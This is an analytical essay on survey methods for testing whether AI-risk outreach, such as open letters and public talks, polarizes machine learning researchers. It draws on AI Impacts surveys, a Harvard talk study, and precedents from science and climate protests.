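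This is probably because people answer such questions in round numbers. Someone who feels that the risk is "smallish but real" writes 5% or 10%, and hardly ever 7%. Because answers cluster at these values, the median can't rise gradually. It stays at 5% until half of the respondents say 10% or more, then jumps. In 2023, 47% gave at least 10% on the general wording, so the median would have doubled if just over 3 respondents in 100 had switched from 5% to 10%.

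The share of respondents who say at least 10% is a better measure because it doesn't jump in that way. In 2024 it was 51% across the three wordings. In 2023 it was about 46.5%, which is the average of the shares for each wording (47%, 51% and 41%) weighted by the number of people who answered it. If AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings in both years, the share rose by 4 or 5 percentage points, with a range of roughly 1 to 8 points from sampling error alone. Concern probably rose a little among the kind of people who answer these surveys.

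### Whether the spread grew

The published summaries give means and medians but no standard deviations. The mean and median still limit the spread. If the median is 5%, the less worried half of respondents must average between 0% and 5%. The overall mean is midway between the averages of the two halves, so knowing it narrows the average of the more worried half to a 5-point range.

On the older question, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Since the less worried half must have averaged between 0% and 5% each year, the more worried half averaged between 23% and 28% in 2022 and between 13% and 18% in 2023. The gap between the two averages was therefore 18 to 28 points in 2022 and 8 to 18 points in 2023, so the spread among respondents shrank or at most stayed about the same.

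This counts against the theory that outreach split the field, because the pause letter and the extinction statement both came out between those two rounds. Grace and colleagues report that the average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so opinion moved away from both extremes.

This result doesn't rule out harm from outreach, though. A fall among the most worried is consistent with backlash without polarization, but it could equally reflect a change in who answered. In 2022, only 73% of those who started the survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023.

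The same calculation can't establish whether the gap between the halves widened or narrowed from 2023 to 2024. On the general extinction wording, the gap was between 22 and 32 points in 2023 and between 17 and 37 points in 2024.

All of this is in percentage points, and the picture could be different in log-odds, where the smallest answers count for much more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. It correctly adds that this doesn't affect the median, but it could change the conclusion of a study of polarization. Grace and colleagues have posted their anonymized data, so an analyst can plot every answer instead of relying on limits like the ones above.

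Other questions in the series come closer to measuring hostility. One asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. The share answering "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" was 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023. If the letters of spring 2023 had made researchers contemptuous of the whole subject, this share should have risen. However, respondents may have been thinking of the general public, which is how Grace and colleagues interpret the result. Support for giving safety research more priority didn't fall either. Most of its rise came between 2016 and 2022, before the letters.

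The answers also don't look split into two camps. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Answers to one question hint that views hardened among respondents who want slower AI progress. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one in 2023 and 34% in 2024, but the share of all respondents who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. The share who chose a faster pace fell from 39% to 34%.

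### Too much happened between the rounds

Even if the spread had clearly grown between 2022 and 2023, two measurements would not have been enough to tell why, because ChatGPT, GPT-4, both open letters and the first serious moves towards regulation all came between them.

Researchers were certainly reacting to the technology. In 2022 their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, one year earlier than the 2016 forecast. Fourteen months later, that date had moved up to 2047. Because their forecasts of what AI can do changed so much, it is hard to show that a letter caused any change in their answers about risk.

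More frequent rounds would help only to a limited extent. AI Impacts could split its list of about 20,000 addresses into 24 random batches and survey one a month. At a 10% response rate, each batch would yield about 80 responses, and the monthly share who say at least 10% would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. A 5-point jump after a letter would be too small to detect. Comparing the whole year before the letter with the whole year after it would cut the uncertainty to about 4 points, making the jump barely detectable, but other events during those two years could also have changed researchers' answers.

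### How another survey arrived at 3%

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), at University College London (UCL), surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and seem to have found less concern about existential risk than the AI Impacts survey did. Portfolio reports that only 3% of the UCL respondents named existential risk when they could give their main concern in their own words. In the AI Impacts survey, half the respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more.

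A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can still worry more about misinformation, which she thinks is already here. The AI Impacts respondents ranked their concerns this way. In 2024, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43% to 46% for scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. An open question measures what comes to mind first, while a question about a probability makes people consider something they may not have thought about for months.

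The UCL figure is also a poor baseline for a study of backlash. A fall from 3% to 1% over the next few years could mean that deepfakes had become a bigger worry while opinions about extinction stayed the same.

AI Impacts criticises the methods of the UCL survey. Its response rate was 4%, its authors chose whom to invite by criteria that AI Impacts calls opaque, and they apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but a 4% response rate is low. Even if both samples were perfect, the different questions would be enough to explain most of the contrast.

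Much smaller changes of wording can matter too. Extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction through AI in general. Yet in 2023, 51% of respondents asked about the narrower version put the probability at 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked about the general version. That gap could be due to chance, but it is about as large as the whole change from 2023 to 2024.

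The effect on timing is large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the 2023 respondents expected machines that can do all human tasks more than 69 years before machines that can do all human jobs.

Even the same question can give different results when different teams ask it. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked authors from the two conferences that AI Impacts had used in 2016 about the five outcomes, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys in both 2016 and 2022. It seems more likely that the median moved from one round number to another because the samples differed a little than that researchers became less worried and then more worried again. Concern appears to have more than doubled by 2022 if the trend line starts with Zhang's figure,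 but not to have changed if it starts with AI Impacts' 2016 figure.

In the most recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. More than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 8% found it not at all plausible, and nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

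Comparing Cybernews's "more than half" with the 34% who preferred slower progress in December 2024 does not establish that researchers have moved towards a slowdown. Cybernews asked a different question, recruited differently (it counted authors of unreviewed preprints as eligible), and surveyed 103 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. Its survey also has no earlier round to compare with.

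The survey's timing is also a problem, because it came after both the Hugging Face break-in and a call for slower AI development on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts. Even a matching survey from the spring couldn't separate the effects of the two events.

### Changed minds and changed samples

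Opinions in a field can become more spread out without anyone changing their mind if the mix of people changes, which is called a composition change. Suppose newcomers to a field put the risk at 30% and everyone else puts it at 3%. If newcomers grow from a tenth to a quarter of the field, the standard deviation rises from 8.1 to 11.7 percentage points and the mean from 5.7% to 9.75%.

When newcomers widen the spread of views, whether that counts as reactive polarization depends on why they came. If a course or a book on AI risk brought them in, it counts, because the spread would have been smaller without outreach. This is true even though no sceptic has become more sceptical and the people who ran the course would call it a success. If they came because ChatGPT made the field exciting, the wider spread is independent divergence. A survey can't tell these cases apart unless it asks people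 when and why they entered the field.

Newer researchers seem slightly more worried. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 54% of those who had spent five or more years in their field and 48% of those who had spent twenty or more. These gaps are too small for a year or two of ordinary turnover to change the overall figure much. But a small group of very worried newcomers would be hard to detect with this measure, because it counts an answer of 5% the same as an answer of 90%.

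Repeated surveys can also lose researchers who stop publishing. AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications, and Portfolio reports that the organisers expect researchers at the leading AI companies to be underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. A researcher who moves from a university to such a company may stop being invited just as she starts to see unreleased systems. If the people who move are more or less worried than their colleagues, the survey will show a shift in opinion even if nobody has changed their mind.

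Changes to the invitation list can also distort comparisons between years. The 2023 survey drew on six venues, up from two in 2022, so Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the old and new venues and found similar opinions. The detailed comparison they published covers when respondents expect AI to reach various milestones, not how dangerous they think it will be. For 2024, the organisers dropped almost a quarter of the responses because the invitations had been sent by mistake. That was sensible, but it could distort the comparison with 2023 unless the earlier list had no such mistake or is corrected in the same way.

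An analyst can partly correct for changes in who responds by reweighting. If half of the 2022 respondents had ten years' experience and only a third of the 2024 respondents did, she counts the experienced ones in 2024 more heavily until the proportions match. She can do the same for region, employer and venue. If the growth in the spread of opinions disappears, composition explains it. If it remains, composition may still be the cause, because she can't reweight by something nobody asked about, such as whether a respondent entered the field through an AI safety course. A simpler check is to compare only people who had published before 2016 across rounds, although some of them will have left the field.

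### People who refuse to answer

A researcher whom outreach has annoyed may stop filling in surveys about AI risk. In that case the backlash removes its own evidence.

Suppose half of a field puts the risk at 1% and half at 20%, and 15% of each half answers a survey. The mean is 10.5% and the standard deviation is 9.5 points. Then a letter irritates the sceptics so much that only 5% of them answer the next round, while the worried half responds at the same rate as before. The overall response rate drops from 15% to 10%, the mean rises to about 15%, and the standard deviation falls to 8.2 points. The field appears to have become more worried and more united because fewer sceptics answered, although no one changed their estimate of the risk.

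The response rate of the AI Impacts survey fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mistaken invitations or simple fatigue could explain the drop. But if even a modest number of researchers with lower estimates stopped responding, that could easily raise the share who say at least 10% by 4 or 5 points.

In one known case, reported by Scientific American, Dietterich refused to take part because of the slant of the questions. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) made the broader criticism that many researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions the possibility that such surveys also attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

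AI Impacts has a fairly strong reply to concerns about selection bias, at least for the 5% median risk estimate from 2023. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Only 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else.

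Grace and colleagues also looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents in public records. Industry workers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Neither group's answers on risk differed much from those of other respondents.

The paper reports that 71% of the respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, but it also gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more. Both figures can't be right unless the two groups were defined differently. This matters because if people interested in the subject tend to give much higher estimates, a small surplus of them could raise the mean and the spread without changing the median.

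Even taken at face value, the checks suggest only that worried volunteers didn't create the 5% median. They don't show whether sceptics became less willing to respond after the letters. Finding that out requires measuring refusal in every round and treating it as an outcome of outreach, like a change of opinion.

AI Impacts has already tried some of the tools, though for other purposes:

- **Asking refusers why.** In 2024 non-respondents could follow a link and give a reason. Twelve did, out of many thousands, and two of them cited the consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down or attention for long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems.
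- **Changing the name on the invitation.** In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including that of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Each combination got a response of 8% to 9% before reminders, so MIRI's name didn't seem to put people off. She warns that this wasn't a careful experiment, since she varied other things as well. It also took place before Yudkowsky demanded a shutdown in *Time*. A properly randomized version, repeated every year, would show whether distrust of the messenger is growing.
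- **Varying the payment.** In 2023 a random 5% of the list initially got an offer of $50 and another 5% got no offer, and the paid group responded much more. If the people who respond only for money turn out to be more sceptical than those who respond for nothing, unpaid surveys overstate concern. AI Impacts suggests going further and paying some people much more than $50.

The payment test is the most useful of the three because it collects answers from some of the missing researchers, so their views don't have to be guessed. It still leaves out researchers who wouldn't take part however much they were paid.

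### Forty-nine people, asked twice

The direct way to tell whether researchers changed their minds or the surveys just reached different people is to question the same people again. Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They contacted the 352 researchers who had answered the 2016 survey and obtained matched pairs of answers from 49 of them (14%).

Forty-nine pairs of answers can reveal a large shift in the average. If individual changes typically vary by about 15 percentage points, the average change has a margin of error of about 4 points. A change in spread is harder to detect. Even if answers are roughly normally distributed and each person's first and second answers are moderately correlated, the standard deviation would have to grow by more than a quarter to be distinguishable from chance. Answers about catastrophe are far from normally distributed, and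 one extreme answer can greatly change the spread. If 49 people all say 5% and one then switches to 90%, the standard deviation rises from zero to 12 points.

Of the 352 people, 303 gave no second answer. If outreach had turned some of them against the subject, they would be the least likely to fill in another questionnaire about it. Both surveys also took place before 2020, so even two answers from all 352 couldn't have shown the effect of the 2023 letters.

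## Surveying the same researchers before and after an outreach event

A survey can measure the effect of a letter or a talk if the same people answer it shortly before and shortly after. Nobody seems to have done this with machine learning researchers, for the 2023 letters or anything since. The closest attempt is a survey of people who went to a book talk at Harvard.

### One evening at Harvard

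On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares summarized the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience had the last 13 minutes. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered an anonymous survey before the talk and 113 answered the same questions afterwards. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the before and after answers of the 89 people whose surveys they could match.

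Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from the AI Impacts question about extinction or a similar outcome. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven probability ranges as answers. The median answer was 40–60% before the talk and 60–80% after it. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the talk, 6 chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one.

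The shifts depended on how much people said they had already heard about the argument:

| Prior familiarity | People | Rose | Fell | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The 89th person had heard nothing at all.)

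Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. Afterwards, the average estimate was higher, but the more familiar people gave lower estimates than newcomers, mostly because the newcomers had raised theirs. This is the pattern we would expect if the talk persuaded some people more than others.

The bottom row is the most relevant to backlash, but it is also the weakest part of the table. Two of the ten experts fell. If those ten were a random sample of such experts, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would fall runs from roughly 3% to 56%. None of the ten rose, but the upper limit for the share who would rise is 31% by the same calculation, so the talk could win over more experts than it loses. Kestin and Soares also call the evidence weak. They suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, for instance that language models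 learn from human writing and so might understand human values better than earlier systems. If so, the two who fell were persuaded by Kestin rather than annoyed by Soares.

"Expert level" also referred to how much people had heard or read about the arguments for existential risk, so a philosopher or a devoted reader of LessWrong could truthfully choose it. Only 8 of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers, in any subject.

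Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk, and the talk may have changed the answers. People who found the argument striking might decide that they had known only a little before, while people who were bored might decide that they had heard it all. Sorting people by those answers would produce something like the table even if prior knowledge made no difference. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this problem.

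There was no comparison audience either, so nobody knows how many people would have chosen a different range an hour later without hearing a talk. Someone whose estimate hovers around 60% could pick either of two ranges at random. Random changes should move about as many people up as down, so they are a poor explanation for a split of 29 to 6, but they could easily explain the changes by two experts.

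Social pressure is a more likely explanation for some of the 29. They had just spent an hour listening to Soares explain why everyone would probably die, and then they answered his questions about it. He also co-authored the study, so he had a stake in the result, and the audience could guess which result he would like. The survey's anonymity reduces this problem somewhat. He and Kestin also published the row in which his talk did worst, which counts in the study's favour.

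The larger obstacle is who came. The title of the book is hardly neutral, and 93% of the matched attendees agreed before the talk that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate was already about ten times the 5% that researchers gave AI Impacts in 2023. An audience like that contains few people for the talk to alienate. The researchers whom the title irritated stayed at home. (Anyone who walked out in disgust is missing too, since 40 people answered only the first survey.)

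It is worth asking researchers how confident they are in their estimates, as Kestin and Soares did. Average confidence in their survey rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, partly because people who kept the same estimate had become surer of it. A sceptic who says 2% both before and after a talk, but is certain of it only afterwards, has hardened his view even though his estimate hasn't changed.

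### When an event interrupts a survey

Unlike a talk, which attendees choose to go to, an open letter can reach people who never asked for it. If the letter appears while a survey is under way, some respondents will have answered before it and others after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, explain when the difference between two such groups measures the effect of the event.

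Comparing answers from before and after the event shows its effect only if the day on which people answer has nothing to do with their opinions and affects their answers only because of the event. Muñoz and colleagues call the first condition temporal ignorability and the second excludability.

Ordinary surveys often fail the first condition because keen people answer early. In most of the 21 countries that Muñoz and colleagues examined in the European Social Survey, interviewers reached the hard-to-reach people later. Researchers who enjoy speculating about AI may answer an invitation the same afternoon, while sceptics may answer only after the third reminder. If a public letter about AI risk comes out after the first group answers and before the second does, the field will appear to have become more sceptical even if nobody changed their mind.

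Muñoz and colleagues use the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015 as their worked example. It happened while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in France. Among 1,867 respondents, those who answered after the attack rated their satisfaction with the government 0.88 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. But they were also younger, better educated and less likely to have voted for the governing party. So Muñoz and colleagues kept only the people interviewed within 20 days of the attack, about 310, or a sixth of the sample, and reweighted those interviewed before it to resemble those interviewed after it. The estimated difference rose to 1.07 points.

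The second condition is harder to meet with AI. Muñoz and colleagues distinguish several ways it can fail, and most of them apply to open letters. Other events can happen at the same time, or opinion may already have been drifting. A letter can also provoke replies, so that researchers react to a week of arguments on social media as much as to the letter itself. This last problem is mild if the question is how the letter affected the field, since the arguments were part of its effect. But another letter that provoked fewer arguments might have a different effect.

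The people behind an event may also choose its date. Muñoz and colleagues give the example of a partisan newspaper that holds back a scandal until it will do the most damage. Organisers of open letters have good reason to publish when AI is already in the news, as happened with "Pacing the Frontier", so the date of the letter isn't random even though the letter is a surprise to researchers.

An analyst can use two checks to help tell whether the letter changed opinions. The first is to pretend that the letter came out on an earlier date and see whether opinions changed then too. If so, opinions were already drifting. The second is to look at a question that AI news should affect but the letter shouldn't, such as when AI will be able to write a publishable paper. If those forecasts jump on the day of the letter, something besides the letter is probably responsible. The second check isn't conclusive,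 because a letter might persuade people that AI is advancing faster than they thought.

Too few studies run such checks. Of the 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, 40 adjusted for differences between the two groups, but only 11 checked for an earlier trend and 6 repeated the analysis with a false event date.

### Precedents from science and climate politics

The March for Science is the closest precedent for outreach that polarized its audience. Scientists and their supporters held rallies across the United States in late April 2017. Motta (2018), in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, surveyed an online panel three days before the march and again two days after it. In the second survey, liberals felt more positive about scientists and conservatives felt more negative, but both groups' attitudes towards scientific research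 had hardly changed.

A survey that asked only about research would have shown no effect from the march. A letter about AI could likewise change what researchers think of its signers without changing the researchers' own risk estimates.

Because Motta surveyed the same people twice, a change in who belonged to each group can't explain the result, and other news had little time to affect their answers in the five days between surveys. But the second survey came only two days after the march, too early to show whether the effect lasted into June. Motta could also group the American public into liberals and conservatives. Machine learning researchers have no such established division, so a study has to group them by something it measured before the event, such as how much they trusted AI safety organisations.

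Protests by Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, may have helped more moderate climate groups. Its members blocked the M25, the motorway around London, from 7 to 11 November 2022. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) presents the study, but the early report by Social Change Lab, which commissioned the polling, gives the most detail.

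Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for protests of this kind, cites that rise in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) as evidence for a radical flank effect, in which extreme activists make moderate ones more popular. But the UN climate summit COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November and could have raised support for any climate group.

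Social Change Lab therefore compared changes in awareness with changes in support. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007), but not of climate policies. If news of the summit had caused the pattern, we would expect both kinds of support to rise with awareness. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because nobody assigned awareness at random, and people who notice more news about a protest group may differ in other ways from people who don't.

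The same data contain a hint of polarization. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil supported climate policies more if they identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, but less if they identified with it little. This difference was highly significant when the analysts compared people's overall levels of awareness and support (p < 0.001), but not when they compared changes from before the protest to after it (p = 0.14). Only the comparison of changes uses the protest itself. The difference in overall levels could exist because committed opponents of climate policy had been following Just Stop Oil for months, with disapproval.

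*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, however, reports experiments in which extreme actions lowered support for the activist group and for climate policies, and didn't help a more moderate group. More extreme actions caused larger drops in support. A survey about AI should therefore measure the effect of a radical wing rather than assume it, by asking separately about people who demand a shutdown and people who work on technical safety. A demand for a shutdown could damage the second group's reputation or improve it by contrast.

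Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, studied climate scepticism among Republicans over a longer period. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one for 1986 to 2014. They also used software to track what politicians said about climate change in the news. Messages from leading politicians, above all Democrats, were associated with shifts in scepticism, including among Republicans. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Republicans reacted against the other party's message, which would be reactive polarization on a national scale.

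Merkley and Stecula's series covers 56 quarters, so no single speech or storm can account for the result. But it shows only an association, and Democrats don't choose at random when to talk about the climate, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans in which they controlled the party cues. Researchers who study AI have only four rounds of AI Impacts surveys, and no party leaders whose statements are as easy to count.

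### Ten days in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began giving selected customers access to GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). During the following week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill all humans, according to NDTV. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his call for slower development.

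Suppose a panel survey had questioned researchers on 1 September and again on the 15th, and the worried had become more worried and the sceptics more sceptical. The new model alone could have caused this, if the two camps interpreted it differently. Or the resignation could have moved the worried, while Amodei's essay made the sceptics more cynical because he heads a company that sells AI. Adding a thousand respondents wouldn't show which explanation was right, because everyone in the panel would have lived through all three events.

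Spreading the interviews over time would leave too few answers, as with monthly surveys. If 600 researchers answered on random days over two months, about 50 would answer in the five days between one event and the next. The difference in the share of worried researchers between two groups of that size would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points. People also take time to react, and someone who answered on 13 September might have first tried the new model that morning.

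Asking people what they had noticed would provide some clues. A researcher who had used the model but never heard of Coxon can't have reacted directly to his resignation. But researchers who follow resignations at AI companies were probably more interested in AI risk to begin with, so comparing them with their colleagues has the same weakness as the Just Stop Oil study.

### Subtracting what usually happens

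If a panel has been running for a while, the analyst can partly separate the effect of a letter from that of a new model released in the same month, by estimating how much a new model normally adds to disagreement and subtracting that from the month's total change.

Suppose the standard deviation of researchers' risk estimates usually grows by 0.1 percentage points a month. On four occasions, a company released a major model in a month with no notable outreach, and the standard deviation grew by 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 points. Subtracting the usual 0.1 leaves 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 points added by the releases, or 0.4 on average. Then a release and an open letter arrive in the same month, and the standard deviation grows by 1.4 points.

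> estimated effect of the letter = 1.4 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.9 points

This apparently large effect may only reflect an unusually divisive fifth release, since the first four differed a lot from one another. Allowing for that, the 95% interval for the letter's effect runs from about −0.1 to 1.9, even if the survey measured the spread perfectly. With ten earlier releases that varied as much, it would run from 0.2 to 1.6 and exclude zero. Major models come out often enough for a panel to collect data on ten releases in a few years, but finding ten that nobody accompanied with a warning would be harder.

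The subtraction also assumes that the latest release was like the others. The panel can check this by asking for forecasts of AI progress. If a typical release brings those forecasts forward by one year and this one brought them forward by two, it may have added 0.8 points to the spread and not 0.4. The letter's share then falls from 0.9 to 0.5. (If the letter itself changed the forecasts, this correction takes away too much.)

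And if letters and new models widen the spread only in combination, the 0.9 points belong to the pair.

Organisations that do outreach could make this analysis much easier by choosing the timing at random. If an organisation has a letter ready and doesn't mind whether it appears in March or May, it could toss a coin. Doing this for a dozen letters and talks would keep the timing of outreach from depending on AI news, and the analyst would no longer have to guess what a normal month looks like. Organisers may well refuse, because they want publicity. Lectures and reading groups would be easier to schedule this way than open letters.

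### How to run the panel

The organisers of a panel survey of machine learning researchers could avoid most of the problems at Harvard, and some of those in September, by taking the following steps.

1. Recruit before anyone knows what the event will be. Invite authors from the main conferences, and describe the topic as neutrally as AI Impacts did. People who join after a letter has appeared may join because of it.

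2. Question everyone at least three times before the event. Two earlier waves give only one earlier change, which isn't enough to show what a normal change looks like. Ask about familiarity with AI risk and trust in the people who warn about it in the first wave, before any outreach can affect the answers.

3. Let chance decide in which week each person answers. With 800 members in eight random groups, 100 people answer each week and everyone answers every eight weeks. When a letter comes out, the 200 people whose turn came in the two weeks before it are a fair comparison for the 200 whose turn comes in the two weeks after.

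4. Ask people which letters, talks and incidents they noticed, but only at the end of the questionnaire, so that the list doesn't influence their other answers. Include a letter that doesn't exist. Some people will remember it, which gives an idea of how far to trust the rest.

5. Ask again after six months. Motta's panel answered two days after the march, and most annoyance fades. Too much else happens in six months for the later wave to prove that the letter caused a change, but it can show whether an earlier change lasted.

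6. Find a comparison audience. For a talk, this could be people who tried to register after the hall was full, since they wanted to come too. The comparison works only if the two audiences would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption called parallel trends.

Randomly assigning people to survey weeks doesn't ensure that the groups who respond are alike. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, point out that some people will answer in one week but not in another. If a letter makes sceptics too angry to reply, fewer of them will be among the later respondents. A panel surveys the same people both times, so the organisers at least know who stopped responding and what those people used to think.

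Using people's earlier answers also makes the results more precise. Suppose risk estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points and people's answers in successive waves are correlated at 0.7. Comparing 200 people before a letter with 200 after it gives the change in the average with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer reduces this to 2.1 points. A change in spread is still hard to detect. Even with normally distributed answers, the standard deviation would have to grow by about 14% before a comparison of two groups of 200 could detect it.

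Sorting people by their earlier answers can make the two camps appear to converge and hide real polarization. Someone who usually says 5% may say 1% on a day when she has just seen a model miscount the letters in a word. An analyst who classes her as a sceptic because of that answer will see her return to 5% in the next wave and conclude that the letter persuaded her. The reverse happens with people who gave an unusually high answer. Analysts can address this by sorting people by their answers in the first wave and measuring the change from the third to the fourth, which is another reason to have several waves before the event. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) also explores combining unexpected events with panel data.

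Whether to include people who never saw the letter depends on the question. Bertoli and colleagues treat everyone who lived through an event as affected by it, because people also hear news from friends and coworkers. That approach suits a study of whether a letter polarized the field. Restricting the analysis to people who say they read the letter answers a narrower question and brings back the problem that readers chose to read it, so they may already have differed from non-readers.

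Questioning people repeatedly also introduces error, because some will remember what they said last time and repeat it. If a letter really raises the average by 5 points but a fifth of the panel repeat their old answers, the study will measure a rise of only about 4. Bertoli and colleagues propose an alternative for events with a known date, such as the publication of a book. Everyone answers two different questionnaires, one before the event and one after, in random order. The analyst then compares people who answered the AI questionnaire before the event with people who answered it afterwards, so nobody sees the same questions twice.

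The alternative needs a large sample. In their simulations, with an effect of 5 points on a 100-point scale and a fifth of the panel repeating their earlier answers, the ordinary panel was the better choice with 1,000 respondents. The alternative became the better choice at around 3,500. AI Impacts got 2,778 responses in its best year, from a single wave, so an ordinary panel is probably the realistic option for machine learning researchers.

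Surveying the same people repeatedly may also change the opinions being measured. Few researchers think about human extinction every eight weeks, and estimating its likelihood that often may lead them to form opinions they wouldn't otherwise have. Organisers can check for this by keeping some people in reserve and surveying them for the first time after the event. If the reserve group and the regular members give similar answers, the repeated questions probably did no harm, but if their answers differ, the survey itself has influenced opinions.

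### Whether LEAP could do the job

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute already runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks a group of experts for forecasts about AI. LEAP surveyed them in April and May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei's essay and the release of Astra that summer. It therefore has a record of what its members thought before these events, which a new panel could not obtain.

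The forecasts themselves are of limited use for studying polarization. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. Two researchers who agree on that date can still disagree completely about whether anyone will survive AGI. A study of spread would also need each member's anonymized answers, not just the median.

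LEAP would have to add questions about which letters and talks its members noticed, what they think of the people behind them, and whether they would supervise a student who wanted to work on AI safety, because forecasts don't measure these things. It should also ask for the probability of a catastrophe in the same words every time. The institute could first ask a random half of the panel the new questions. If that half's forecasts then diverged from the other half's, the new questions would be the likely reason.

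LEAP's members include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, so there may be too few machine learning researchers among them to measure how widely those researchers' views vary. All of the members also agreed to keep making forecasts about AI, which a researcher who considers the subject a waste of time would be unlikely to do. LEAP could show whether outreach divided experts who are willing to think about the future of AI, but it probably leaves out the people most likely to have stopped listening.

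## Comparing countries and subfields with different exposure to outreach

News of a new AI model reaches researchers everywhere within days, but some of them hear far more than others from people who think AI could kill everyone. If disagreement grows faster among those who hear more, outreach may be the reason. This comparison could separate the effect of outreach from that of AI progress even when both happen in the same week. A panel survey can't do this if all its members experienced both.

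### Subtracting the growth in a less exposed group

Economists study policies such as minimum wages with difference-in-differences, which means subtracting the change in a place that didn't adopt the policy from the change in a place that did. Fernández-Val, van Vuuren and colleagues (2024) note in *A simple distributional difference-in-differences estimator for univariate and bivariate outcomes* that most of this research estimates only the average effect, but an analyst can do the same subtraction with the spread of outcomes.

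Suppose two surveys, one before a year of intensive outreach and one after it, measure the standard deviation of researchers' risk estimates in log-odds.

| Subfield | Before | After | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavily exposed | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Lightly exposed | 1.18 | 1.38 | 0.20 |

> estimated effect of outreach on spread = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10

If the heavily exposed subfield's spread would also have grown by 0.20 without the outreach (the parallel trends assumption), outreach accounts for a third of the growth in that spread.

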